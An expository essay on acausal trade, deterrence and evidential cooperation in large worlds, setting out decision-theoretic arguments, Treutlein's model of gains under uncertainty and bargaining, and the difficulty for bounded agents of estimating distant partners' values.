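# Acausal trade and deterrence: can bounded agents estimate the payoffs?

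## What acausal deals are and what goes into their payoff

The term "acausal deal" covers both acausal trade and acausal deterrence, which are arrangements between agents who cannot affect each other or communicate. The agents might be too far apart for light ever to travel between them, or in separate universes, if there is more than one. Each works out what the other probably wants and how it probably behaves, and acts on that. In acausal trade, each agent benefits the other because it predicts that the other does the same. In acausal deterrence, one agent discourages another from some act by having a policy of responding with a penalty or withholding a reward, and the other agent can only infer that the policy exists.

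Acausal deals are a topic in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Writers on acausal trade have often had in mind superintelligent machines that could reason about each other's decision procedures in detail. Humans cannot do this because they are bounded agents, with limited computing power, limited evidence and a limited grasp of their own minds. Before asking whether a bounded agent can estimate what an acausal deal is worth, we have to ask whether such deals make sense at all, a question usually introduced with a two-player game.

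### The prisoner's dilemma with a near-copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version in Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985), each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. They play only once, so neither can earn a reputation or punish the other later, and each cares only about her own money.

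Now consider what Ann should do when she plays against a near-copy of herself. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes near-copies who differ only in ways that don't affect the choice, such as having forgotten a childhood memory or being better at basketball.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), Ann should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probability of an outcome may depend on the act only through causation. Ann's choice causes nothing in the other room, so the probability q that the near-copy cooperates is the same for both acts, however alike the players are. She expects 3q dollars from cooperating and 4q + 1 from defecting, so defecting is better by q + 1 dollars, whatever q is.

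Under evidential decision theory (EDT), Ann should treat her choice as evidence of what the near-copy will choose, and pick the act with the higher expected payoff. If p is the probability that the near-copy chooses as Ann does, she expects 3p dollars from cooperating and 5 − 4p from defecting, so she should cooperate if p exceeds 5/7, about 71 per cent. At 90 per cent, she expects $2.70 from cooperating and $1.40 from defecting. At 50 per cent, she expects $1.50 from cooperating and $3.00 from defecting, so she should defect, as under CDT.

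In this literature, correlation means how much an agent's own choice should change its belief about what another agent chooses. This differs from statistical correlation. Oesterheld points out that two agents who kept making the same decision would show no correlation in the resulting data.

To many people the evidential reasoning looks like magic. Hofstadter answered with the example of two schoolchildren in distant counties who each divide 507 by 13. When one of them corrects her answer from 49 to 39, she also comes to expect 39 on the other child's sheet, though nothing on that sheet has changed. A critic can reply that changing one's picture of the world is a poor substitute for changing the world. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with reducing suffering, argues that in a lawful universe nothing ever happens that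 was not going to happen, so the same complaint would apply to flipping a light switch. A defender of CDT will respond that flipping the switch causes the light to come on, while cooperating causes nothing in the other room. Both sides agree on those facts but disagree about whether the difference bears on what Ann should do.

A third approach, updateless choice, is to follow the policy that looked best before one learned particular facts about one's situation. Against the near-copy, it recommends cooperating, as EDT does, because the two players will probably settle on the same policy and both do better if that policy is to cooperate. The two approaches differ when a player learns something new. Oesterheld describes a game with twenty similar players in which sending in "C" adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, while "D" adds $5 to one's own. If everyone cooperates, each gets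 $38; if everyone defects, each gets $5. Ann is on her way to post her "C" when a postal worker with an excellent record of prediction tells her that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice is now almost no further evidence about theirs, so under EDT she should switch to "D". But the postal worker tells every player something similar, so they all switch and the forecast comes true. If the players had decided beforehand to cooperate no matter what they heard, they would have had reason to expect a better forecast.

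An updateless agent sometimes knowingly takes a loss, as another of Oesterheld's cases shows. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks Ann for $100, and on heads it gives her $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, paying only loses her $100, but an updateless agent pays anyway. A civilisation in a distant deal could be in a similar position if it discovered that it was the rich party with little to gain.

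Followers of CDT can cooperate in some of these cases if they commit early. If Ann knows that someone will copy her tonight and set the copies to play against her tomorrow, she can resolve now to cooperate, and her resolution causes the copies to cooperate too. This doesn't work for most of the deals discussed here, because the inhabitants of a distant galaxy will not be copied from Ann after she makes her resolution. Oesterheld allows a limited exception if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, since future branches of our world would descend from us.

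### How many philosophers reject the premise

Philosophers have debated this mainly through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that Ann would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that she would also take an open box containing $1,000. Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the dilemma is a pair of Newcomb problems, one per prisoner. He held that it is rational to defect in the dilemma and to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, he explained that two-boxers take both because the million is either already there or not, and we have no say in which.

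Many philosophers agree with him. In the 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, 39 per cent of the 1,071 philosophers who answered were two-boxers and 31 per cent were one-boxers (*Survey Results*). A further 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. The gap is far wider among specialists. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same survey, reports that 73 per cent of 48 decision theorists take both boxes and 21 per cent take one. That sample is small, and the question was about a single puzzle rather than acausal deals. Still, someone who takes both boxes for the causal reason should also reject most acausal deals from the start. On that view, the partner's contribution does not depend on anything one does, so one would give something up and get nothing in return, which leaves nothing to estimate.

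The estimate therefore matters only to someone who gives EDT or updateless choice at least some credence. (Acting on EDT while doubting it brings a difficulty of its own, about small probabilities and large stakes.)

### From superrationality to distant civilisations

Hofstadter first published his discussion in *Scientific American* in June 1983, along with the results of an experiment. He had written to twenty friends asking each to choose "C" (cooperate) or "D" (defect), and the choice counted as that person's move against all nineteen others. Each would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

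Hofstadter had hoped for twenty C's. He argued that if there is a rational answer, every rational player will reach it, so the only outcomes worth comparing are all C's and all D's. He called thinkers superrational if they are rational, count on each other to be rational, count on each other to count on it, and so on. His friends were evidently not superrational. Even those who cooperated mostly did so for other reasons. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

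The philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagined a universe in two halves, with himself in one and his exact double in the other. If he throws a stone, his double throws one too, so by throwing he can make certain that a bird dies in a place he can never reach. He called this "quasi-causing" and thought it guaranteed results as well as true causation does.

Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) based an ethical theory on the same kind of reasoning. An agent that resembles others can learn something about how they will treat it from how it treats them. Contributors to the web forum LessWrong later dropped the resemblance requirement. In their account of acausal trade, the two agents may differ in design and goals, and neither needs direct evidence that the other exists. Each has to assign some probability to the existence of a partner that can predict it and wants something it can provide.

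In a 2017 paper, Oesterheld returned to resemblance and asked what follows if the universe is very large. He prefers to argue from similar ways of deciding rather than from shared rationality, and he doubts that the conditions often hold on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. We lack that evidence about distant agents in a vast universe, some of whom probably think about such problems much as we do. He called the resulting proposal multiverse-wide superrationality. It is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), and it means benefiting distant agents because one's own choice is evidence that similar agents choose likewise. CLR and its predecessor carried out some of the work on ECL, but CLR's *Overview* of the work says that ECL is not currently one of CLR's research priorities.

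### Trade, ECL and deterrence compared

People often confuse these ideas, and an example helps to separate them. Imagine two civilisations, Aster and Briar, that can never meet. The people of Aster care only about reducing suffering, and their own world has little left to reduce. The people of Briar care about art. Their world has plenty of it, but also many suffering animals that they have never tried to help. (Oesterheld uses this pairing of values, but not these names.) Each civilisation could do a lot for the other's values while giving up little of what it values itself.

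Suppose first that Aster and Briar both have enormous computers. Aster's scientists build a detailed model of how Briar decides, and find that Briar will relieve its animals' suffering if and only if it predicts, from its model of Aster, that Aster will foster art. So Aster fosters art. This is acausal trade by mutual prediction. Cheating does not help, because an accurate model of Aster would include the plan to cheat.

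ECL is still possible without the computers. The people of Aster now know nothing in particular about Briar, but they know they can add either 1 unit to the fulfilment of their own values or 100 units to that of others, as in Oesterheld's illustration. If very many civilisations exist, some of them reason as Aster does but want different things, and face the same kind of choice. By choosing to add the 100 units, the people of Aster gain evidence that those others, perhaps including Briar, do the same.

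CLR describes ECL as relying on looser assumptions than trade by prediction in one way, since no agent has to simulate another. But it also relies on a stronger assumption, which CLR concedes is far from trivial: an agent's own decision has to predict the decisions of agents who are not exact copies of it and want other things. ECL also doesn't require any two agents to help each other. Aster might help a civilisation that can do nothing for it, and receive help from one that it cannot benefit, so long as all of them follow the same policy.

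As an example of deterrence, suppose Briar is tempted to stage blood sports as a form of art. Aster adopts a policy of fostering art in its own world unless Briar holds the games. Aster cannot announce this policy, so Briar has to infer that a civilisation like Aster probably exists, hates blood sports, and would really let its own art decline in response. Aster cannot observe Briar either, so it has to predict whether the games take place. If Briar draws the right inference and refrains, Aster never has to withhold its support for art. If Briar never thinks of Aster, the policy has no effect on what Briar does. In that case, if Aster had chosen an active penalty instead of a withheld reward, it would spend resources on the penalty and gain nothing.

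### Why estimation is harder than in ordinary trade

Most of this work is unnecessary in ordinary trade. Someone buying apples at a market needs to know what they are worth to her and what the seller charges. She doesn't need to know why the seller prefers the money, because his agreement shows that he does. She can also check the apples afterwards, complain if they are rotten, and choose better next week.

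The parties to an acausal deal can't negotiate beforehand or check afterwards whether the other complied. Each agent has to estimate for itself whether a partner exists, what it would accept, which of several possible bargains it has in mind, and whether it keeps its side. The agent never gets feedback, so if it overestimates its partners, it has no bad results to learn from. A civilisation with vast computers might make up for some of this missing information by running simulations, but a bounded agent can only make rough inferences from the few minds it knows, which on Earth are mostly human.

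More evidence would not always help, either. Ann learned more about the other players from the postal worker's forecast, but it also removed her evidential reason to cooperate. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". An agent can avoid this problem by choosing updatelessly, but only if it can keep to a policy after learning facts that count against it.

ECL requires less than mutual prediction, and CLR presents it as something that people living now could take part in. In the same text, CLR acknowledges that it is very hard to tell which features of one's reasoning have to match another agent's, and that it is far from clear whether the idea gives any practical guidance. Even the least demanding kind of deal for a human to enter therefore depends on a quantity that its advocates do not know how to measure.

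### The payoff in words

To calculate its payoff from an acausal deal, an agent takes the value of what its partners would give and weights it by the chance that they exist, want something the agent can supply, and act on a policy linked to the agent's own. It then subtracts the value of what it would give up itself. The agent compares this payoff with the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a deal.

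Only linked contributions count towards the payoff of acting, because gifts that would arrive whatever Aster did give it no reason to act. Take Oesterheld's numbers again and suppose Aster has one partner, and each can give the other 100 units by giving up 1. Helping is worthwhile for Aster if it raises the chance of receiving the 100 by more than one percentage point. A partner who is 60 per cent likely to help in either case gives Aster no reason to help, while one whose chance of helping rises from 2 to 5 per cent if Aster helps adds an expected 3 units, three times what Aster gives up. The same calculation applies to deterrence, except that the partner contributes by refraining from an act.

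An estimate therefore needs five inputs:

1. Who the partners are: whether any exist, how many there are, and what sort of agents they are.
2. What they want, and whether one can supply it. A civilisation that cares only about its own region of space gains nothing from what happens in ours.
3. What one wants oneself, since an agent that misjudges its own values will misprice both the gift and the cost.
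4. How closely the choices are linked, which is the matter of correlation.
5. Whether threats are in play, because a policy of responding to penalties may give others a reason to threaten them.

An agent could estimate each of these and still be wrong to trust the total. Nearly all of the expected value might come from a tiny probability of an enormous payoff, which makes the choice Pascal-like, after Pascal's wager on an infinite reward in heaven. Or the agent might have no justified view on whether making the deal would have better or worse effects overall than not making it, which philosophers call cluelessness.

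## How doubt about the partner and the terms changes the gain

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives a formula for what an agent can expect from ECL. His model has n agents, each of them a civilisation in its own universe, where "universe" can simply mean a region too far away to affect the others. Each agent has a type, which is its values together with its situation and options. It knows its own type and has to guess everyone else's. Agents of the same type face the same choice with the same information, so Treutlein assumes that they all do the same thing. The expected utility of an agent of type t is then

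EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′|t) × u(t′, t)

Here u(t, t) is the utility that an agent of type t produces for itself in its own universe, and u(t′, t) is the utility that an agent of type t′ produces for an agent of type t. The probability that an agent of type t assigns to any given other agent being of type t′ is p(t′|t). The sum Σ adds the products of p(t′|t) and u(t′, t) over all types, including t, since some of the other agents may also be of type t. The number of other agents is n − 1.

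The formula gives the expected utility of a plan for what every type does. A deal is one such plan, and each type pursuing only its own values is another. An agent finds its gain from the deal by comparing the expected utilities of the two plans.

If n is large, the first term hardly matters. Among a million agents, an agent's own contribution enters the total once and the contributions of the others enter 999,999 times, so Treutlein drops it. This doesn't make helping free. An agent that decides to give something up learns that the others of its type are giving it up too, and it loses what they would otherwise have produced for the values they share. So a deal benefits type t if

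Σ p(t′|t) × (what type t′ adds for t) > p(t|t) × (what type t gives up)

where the sum on the left now leaves out t itself. If an agent is certain that everyone else is of its own type, the left side is zero and no trade is possible.

Take Aster and Briar again, where each can give the other 100 units by giving up 1. Suppose these are the only two types and both keep to the deal. Aster gains if 100 times the probability of meeting a Briar exceeds 1 times the probability of meeting another Aster, which is true when more than one civilisation in 101 is like Briar.

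Some civilisations might have suitable values but decide in ways unrelated to Aster's reasoning. Treutlein shows that this doubt enters the formula in the same way as doubt about types, by reducing the weight of those civilisations. With a large n, only the relative weights matter. Suppose half of all civilisations are like Aster and half like Briar, and only one in a thousand of either kind decides as Aster does. The deal is still good for Aster, because its gains and losses have shrunk by the same factor. If instead half of the Aster-like civilisations decide as Aster does, but only one in a thousand of the Briar-like ones do, Aster expects to lose 0.25 units and receive 0.05 for every other civilisation in existence, so it should decline. Aster therefore needs to know how common its way of deciding is among civilisations with other values, compared with those that share its own.

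### Square-root returns and the double decrease

So far each gift has had a fixed size. In Treutlein's worked examples, agents choose how much to give, and spending on any one goal has diminishing returns. Diminishing returns are a good reason to trade. An agent that spends everything on its own values gets very little from the last bit of spending, so it can start helping others at almost no cost. (Treutlein credits this observation to the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote about it as "marginal charity".)

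In one example, two types of agent are equally common overall. Each agent divides one unit of resources between the two types' goals, and the utility it produces for a goal is the square root of what it spends on that goal. Each agent believes with probability p that another agent is of its own type. Treutlein considers values of p of at least 0.5, since he finds it more plausible that agents think their own type is the more likely one.

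Without a deal, everyone spends the whole unit on its own goals. An agent then gets 1 from each agent of its own type and nothing from the rest, so it expects p from each of the others. Under the deal, both types choose the split that gives them the largest total. What an agent produces for its own type counts for p in that total, and what it produces for the other type counts for 1 − p, because those are the probabilities that the recipients assign to there being such a contributor. The best split produces utilities in the ratio of p to 1 − p, and each agent then expects √(1 − 2p(1 − p)). Compared with what it would have had anyway, its gain is

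√(1 − 2p(1 − p))/p − 1

This comes to about 41 per cent at p = 0.5, 5.4 per cent at p = 0.75 and 0.6 per cent at p = 0.9. Halving belief in the other type from 50 to 25 per cent removes about seven-eighths of the gain.

The gain falls this fast because a partner is half as likely to exist at p = 0.75 as at p = 0.5, and what it gives is worth less than half as much. At p = 0.5, each agent spends half of its resources on the other type, which is worth 0.71 to a recipient. At p = 0.75, each spends only a tenth, which is worth 0.32. Stuart Armstrong, who has written a series of posts on acausal trade, named this combined effect the double decrease, and Treutlein reproduces it here.

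The effect also appears with a single possible partner. Suppose that a giver loses x²/2 units of utility by giving x units, and that each side thinks the other exists with probability q. They do best by giving q units each. Each side then loses q²/2 and expects q² in return, so its expected gain is q²/2. That is 0.5 with a certain partner and 0.005, a hundredth as much, with a partner who is 10 per cent likely. If each side gave a full unit regardless of q, its expected gain would be q − ½, which is a loss whenever the partner is less than 50 per cent likely. Giving less is the sensible response to doubt, but both sides can work that out, so each also receives less.

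So an agent can't estimate its gain from the expected number of partners alone. Suppose each partner is a separate case like the one above, with its own gift and its own cost. A hundred certain partners are worth 50 units, while a thousand who are each 10 per cent likely are worth 5, even though the expected number is a hundred in both cases.

Doubt reduces the gain less when the two sides agree about which type is rare. In one of Treutlein's examples, again with square-root returns, everyone believes that three-quarters of agents are of the first type and a quarter are of the second. The common type gains more than a fifth from the deal, and the rare type gains more than half. When each type believes that three-quarters of agents are of its own type, each gains only 5.4 per cent. So the gain depends on what a potential partner believes about us as well as what we believe about it.

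### Why the gain falls more slowly with logarithmic returns

In the square-root example, an agent gains little from a partner who gives little. This changes if utility is the logarithm of resources spent. Suppose each agent has a billion units. Spending all of them on one goal produces a utility of 20.7, and spending half produces 20.0, so an agent can give away half its resources and lose only about 3 per cent of the utility it produces for itself.

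With logarithmic utilities, each agent in Treutlein's deal spends a share p of its resources on its own type's goals and a share 1 − p on the other's. At p = 0.9, a partner gives away a tenth of its resources, which produces 89 per cent of the utility that all of them would have produced. In the square-root example, a partner at the same p gives away 1.2 per cent, which produces 11 per cent of the possible utility. With logarithms, the partner is still less likely to be there, but the second decrease, in the utility that the partner's contribution produces, almost disappears.

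The table gives the gains that follow from Treutlein's formulas.

| Belief that another agent is of the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units each | Logarithmic returns, a billion units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

Treutlein connects the logarithmic case with the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", a future with so many resources that reaching a deal matters far more than getting a large share. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, discussed humanity rather than distant civilisations. He asked what would happen if we suddenly had a thousand times as many resources, and suggested that fighting over them might then look silly, because cooperating would be a safer way to end up better off.

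The percentages for the two kinds of returns are not strictly comparable, because utility has no natural zero and moving the zero changes every percentage. Comparing how fast the gain itself shrinks is safer. As belief in the other type falls from 50 to 10 per cent, the gain in utility falls by a factor of about 37 with square-root returns, and by a factor of about 5.5 with logarithmic returns and a billion units.

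Neither curve describes any actual civilisation, and trade does worse than under either one if returns do not diminish at all. In that case, if both types are equally good at serving either goal, no deal of this kind produces a gain once each agent thinks its own type is the more likely one. So even an agent that knew p exactly would need to know how quickly its own returns and its partners' returns diminish before it could tell whether the deal would produce a large gain or none.

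### The terms of the deal

These figures all assume that the parties have settled on the same deal. A simpler example of Treutlein's, in which two agents know everything about each other, shows why that matters. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's goals gives her one unit of utility. Spending on Bob's goals has diminishing returns, calculated separately for each agent: if one of them spends y units, Bob gets √(2y), and his total utility is the sum of the two amounts. If both spend only on their own goals, Alice has 10 units of utility and Bob has 3.16. If each instead spends one unit on the other's goals, Bob has 4.24 and Alice still has 10, so the first allocation was wasteful.

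Two agents still waste some of the possible gain as long as they trade off their goals at different rates. Suppose Alice treats a unit of Bob's utility as worth one of her own, while Bob treats it as worth three of hers. Each does what is best by those weights, and Alice ends up with 10 and Bob with 4. If both had used a weight of two, Bob would still have had 4, but Alice would have had 11. Alice loses everything she stood to gain because they disagree about the weights, even though both sincerely tried to cooperate.

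Treutlein proves this in general. If every party maximises the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with positive weights, they reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. If their options vary smoothly and their weights differ, they don't. (Where options have sharp corners, he expects that slightly different weights can still lead to an efficient outcome.)

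The proof does not determine which weights to use. Oesterheld's 2017 paper suggested rescaling each agent's utilities to have the same variance, then adding them. Treutlein objects that this can leave a party worse off than without the deal. In his counterexample, one player can give up 1 unit to provide 3 to another, who has nothing worth giving in return. The two players' utilities already have the same variance, so the rule requires the first player to make the sacrifice, and a rational agent that could foresee this would refuse the deal.

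Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome directly with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If Alice and Bob would each pursue only their own goals without a deal, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals under this solution. Alice then gets about 11.3 and Bob about 3.85, so both do better than they would without a deal.

Agents in ECL don't bargain, so the Nash bargaining solution can only serve as a focal point, which separate agents pick because they expect others to pick it. Treutlein argues that distant reasoners might well find it. It follows from a few plausible conditions, including that the outcome is efficient and doesn't depend on the units used to measure anyone's utility. Models in which impatient parties take turns making offers also lead to it. Its best-known rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives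 each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Treutlein finds the conditions behind that solution more contrived when there are many parties, and he reports that Google Scholar searches return more than ten times as many papers on Nash's.

The search results are weak evidence about alien mathematicians. Treutlein concedes that Nash's solution came first and that Nash is the more famous name. He also describes the inference from "I would settle on this solution" to "they would settle on it too" as a judgement of psychological plausibility, not a game-theoretic proof. His own results don't supply a proof, because they don't single out the Nash solution. He uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which each agent's action is the best one available given what that action indicates about the others. The Nash solution is a dependency equilibrium,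 but so is every other outcome that is at least as good for everyone as pursuing their own values separately.

### What happens without a deal

The Nash solution also depends on the disagreement point, which is difficult to identify when there are no negotiations that could break down. An obvious candidate is that each agent pursues only its own values in its own universe. (Another has each side choose its fallback to strengthen its bargaining position, which brings in threats.)

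Treutlein found a problem with the obvious candidate, which is what each civilisation would get without a deal. Suppose that when two civilisations pursue their separate goals, they get 5 units each and a third civilisation gets 15, partly as a by-product of what they do. If the first two instead pursue a goal they share, they get 8 each and the third gets only 5. No possible outcome gives the first two 8 each and the third 15. Any deal that guarantees the third civilisation 15 must therefore leave at least one of the other two with less than 8, when they could have had 8 each by ignoring the third.

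Smaller groups can have a reason to split off even when no such by-product exists. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 units each on their own. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, although the third can do very little for the others. The first two could get 5 each by dealing only with each other. So to work out what it gains from cooperating, Aster has to know what it would get otherwise, which depends on the smaller deals the others would make without it.

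Treutlein suggests a different disagreement point, which is what each agent could get by itself if the others, without threatening it, made whichever efficient deals among themselves were worst for it. He shows that when utilities add up across universes, there is always an outcome that no smaller group would want to leave under those assumptions. But to calculate this point, an agent would have to consider every group that might form, which is much harder than working out what it would do alone.

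### Whether agents can agree on what counts as cooperating

Both players in a prisoner's dilemma have an option labelled "cooperate", but distant civilisations' options have no such labels. Aster might be deciding whether to fund museums while Briar is deciding whether to treat wild animals for parasites, and a third civilisation might have options that neither could imagine. It is not obvious why Aster should be able to infer anything about Briar's decision from its own.

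Defenders of ECL reply that the agents' decisions can correlate at a more general level. Each agent can ask whether to commit to benefiting the combined values of all the agents that cooperate in this way. That choice looks much the same to Aster and Briar, however different their concrete options are. If Aster makes the commitment, it gains evidence that Briar does too, and each can then work out what the commitment requires in its own situation. Treutlein similarly models ECL as a one-off decision, which might be a commitment to a policy or to maximising some compromise between everyone's values.

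The reply works only if many different agents would think of the commitment, can keep it, and face it in similar enough circumstances. The last condition is doubtful for a civilisation that already knows it is unusually rich and has little to gain. Treutlein simply assumes that agents can bind themselves and will not revise the compromise when they learn more about their situation, which is a strong assumption to make about humans.

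Even if all of these conditions hold, the commitment only deals with the difference in options. Agents still need a set of weights to combine their values. When Alice and Bob used different weights, Alice gained nothing, even though both were trying to benefit their combined values. So the general commitment gives an agent a goal, but the agent cannot estimate the payoff without also estimating how far its partners' weights differ from its own.

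### Assumptions that may fail

Treutlein thinks his model could support preliminary simulations, but he does not present it as a tool for calculating the value of ECL. He lists several assumptions that might not hold.

Treutlein's model assumes that all agents start from the same prior probabilities over types, that they differ only because each has learned its own type, and that they all know this about each other. This common prior lets an agent work out what its partners believe, and therefore what they would accept. Treutlein calls the assumption unrealistic, at least for ECL among humans. Without it, the gains might shrink further, or the analysis might fail completely. He also doesn't model doubt about which bargaining solution the others choose, so the percentages in the table don't account for mismatched terms.

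The model also assumes that what an agent values adds up across universes. This holds for an agent that wants to maximize total happiness, but not for one that cares about average happiness, because the value of making one more happy person then depends on how happy everyone else is. It also fails for an agent that values a good less the more of it exists anywhere. Treutlein's proof that a stable outcome always exists relies on this assumption, and he says it is unclear what happens when some agents' values violate it.

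Finally, the examples have two types and a very large number of agents. With a million agents and two equally common types, an agent expects about half a million others of each type, so its own contribution is negligible. If there are instead a million equally common types, it expects about one of each, and its contribution counts for as much as anyone else's. Treutlein warns that the situation could then resemble a deal among a few parties. He leaves open whether the values of distant agents fall into a few clusters or are nearly as numerous as the agents.

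## Finding out who the partners are and what they want

In Treutlein's model, each agent already knows how likely others are to be of each type. A real agent has to estimate those probabilities. It could try to model particular partners in detail, as Aster's scientists did with Briar. Or it could estimate how common various values are across many civilisations and try to help many of them at once, without knowing anything specific about any one.

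### Modelling particular partners

Aster's scientists had an enormous computer and knew which civilisation to model. In practice, an agent wouldn't know this, so it would have to think up possible civilisations and judge which of them exist and are worth dealing with. The answers to 266 yes-or-no questions are enough to distinguish more possible civilisations than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰), but they would describe only a small part of a human society.

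Suppose Aster identifies Briar anyway. If each tries to predict the other by simulating it, Aster has to simulate Briar simulating Aster, and so on without end. Andrew Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that agents can avoid this regress by writing proofs instead of running simulations. He recommends Payor's Lemma, a short result in the logic of provability.

To apply the lemma to a deal, let C be the statement that both sides keep it. Each side's policy is to keep the deal if it can prove the conditional "if C is provable, then C is true". Suppose C were provable. The conditional would then be provable too, because any conditional with a provable conclusion is. Both sides would therefore keep the deal, which makes C true. This argument establishes the conditional, so both sides can prove it, and both keep the deal without simulating each other.

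Although this removes the regress, each side still has to know that the other has exactly this policy. Two computer programs could find this out by reading each other's code, but Aster has no access to Briar's.

Another question is whether the effort is worthwhile. A 2026 post on LessWrong defended acausal trade with a story about a student of history. She learns that a lost civilisation wanted apples left in particular places and would donate to charity in return. Its descendants might still exist and make the donation, so she leaves an apple. One reply objected that the parties to an acausal deal have no such historical record. Without it, civilisations that care about apples in that spot might make up one in 10¹⁰⁰ of the possibilities, or fewer, and perhaps half of those would want the spot kept free of apples. An agent that divided its computing power in proportion could devote less than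 one atom, for one nanosecond, to working out what they want. The critic added that even a superintelligence could not model so many candidates accurately.

The number is only illustrative, and dividing effort this way assumes that no partner offers vastly more than the rest. The reasoning still holds for a single partner. If a partner accounts for a share s of the possibilities and a deal with it would be worth B, learning about it is worth at most s × B. Faster computers reduce the time needed to model each partner, but they don't make any given partner more likely to exist. The objection is much weaker if many possible partners want similar things, because what an agent learns about one of them applies to others.

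### Estimating what many partners want

Oesterheld relies on that possibility. He points out that someone cooperating with distant agents does not have to benefit any particular species, so long as the help reaches many of them. How hard this is depends on how values are distributed. If they form small, separate islands, help that narrowly misses its target benefits nobody. They might instead fill one continuous region, so that a near miss still benefits partners with slightly different values. On Earth, many people hold the moral views of the Bible and many hold those of the Quran, but few hold a mixture. Oesterheld thinks this is partly an accident of history. In a large enough universe, some civilisations hold the mixtures that are rare here, such as a Bible that requires fasting during Ramadan.

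Near misses could matter a great deal if human values are fragile, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, argues. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks a dislike of boredom, and so spends eternity replaying a single perfect experience. Oesterheld thinks values are fragile, but less so than Yudkowsky claims, because a repetitively happy world is still much better than one full of suffering. He admits that this judgement may just reflect his own priorities.

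Oesterheld starts from evolution to estimate the distribution. On conventional views of physics, nearly all agents have evolved or descend from agents that did. Evolution gives a species the preferences that helped its ancestors reproduce, such as a tendency to hold grudges, which is useful only to animals that live in groups and remember who wronged them. He is reasonably confident that many extraterrestrials care about satisfying the preferences of some others, such as innocent agents who can return a favour. Beyond that, he thinks the results of evolution are probably very difficult to predict. Some civilisations destroy themselves or never settle space, so their values should count for less. Others may have handed over control to artificial intelligences whose values differ from their builders'.

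Human moral psychology can supply candidates for what the partners value. Oesterheld suggests listing what humans value and asking whether evolution would favour each item elsewhere, without inventing reasons why our own habits must be universal. Only values that concern distant things matter here. For example, someone may support legalising cannabis and still be uneasy when her daughter smokes it, but only her support for legalisation is relevant to how she values what happens in distant civilisations.

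He found almost no research on how people care about alien civilisations, so he draws on construal level theory, which holds that people think in similarly abstract ways about anything remote in time, space or social distance. In one experiment he cites, Bain and colleagues (2013) asked people to imagine society in 2050 after changes such as the legalisation of marijuana or a rise in atheism. People reliably supported a change if they thought it would make others more caring and moral. Their expectations about crime, poverty, technology or the economy mattered less, or only in a few contexts.

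If distant agents are similar, a utilitarian who wants to cooperate with them should care much more about people's characters. But Oesterheld treats the result only as an illustration. The participants may have valued kindness as a sign of general welfare, which the study did not ask about, and findings in social psychology often fail to replicate. "Moral" also means different things to a devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim.

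He takes another hint from moral foundations theory, in which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph divide morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The last three are usually tied to a particular group, so Aster can't do much for an alien patriot by encouraging its own citizens to be patriotic. But it can relieve suffering, and anyone who cares about suffering will value that wherever it happens. Fairness is less straightforward, because a progressive may see redistribution as fair while a libertarian sees it as unfair.

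The partners in ECL are also limited to agents who would think of ECL and accept it, so they aren't a random sample of evolved agents. Oesterheld looked for evidence about such people on Earth and found little. Among philosophers, choices in Newcomb's problem barely correlate with other views (the strongest correlation he reports is 0.15). On LessWrong, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by about ten to one in the 2012 and 2013 surveys. Members of LessWrong and related communities were overwhelmingly liberal and more concerned about animals than most people in the West. But they may be unrepresentative of distant cooperators, just as computer users in 1970 were unrepresentative of computer users today. Many of them have also read the same few authors, so thousands of survey responses may provide little more evidence than one independent response would.

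Oesterheld calls the survey evidence "very weak" and claims only "at least weak evidence" overall about what distant cooperators want. That seems right, because all the evidence comes from one planet and the evolutionary arguments support claims about broad tendencies much better than claims about particular values.

### What an agent can do with weak evidence

Oesterheld says so little is known that it seems impossible to work out whether ECL favours or opposes the death penalty, abortion or mass surveillance. But he thinks it favours values that many agents share. For example, suppose a thousand civilisations each give half their weight to welfare everywhere and half to their own traditions. A unit of resources spent on welfare is worth half a unit to each civilisation, or 500 units in total, while a unit spent on one civilisation's traditions is worth half a unit to that civilisation and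 nothing to the others.

He lists several complications. Some agents care only about their own traditions and would lose from such a shift. Others might put their traditions ahead of welfare up to a point. For some local values, such as support for a particular religion, opponents may be as common as supporters.

Even a correct guess about what a partner wants may not help. Oesterheld imagines a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who value only new and interesting mathematics, and only the first time they hear it. We don't know what they have already proved, and they could probably prove anything we could. So an agent has to estimate what a partner can already do for itself as well as what it wants.

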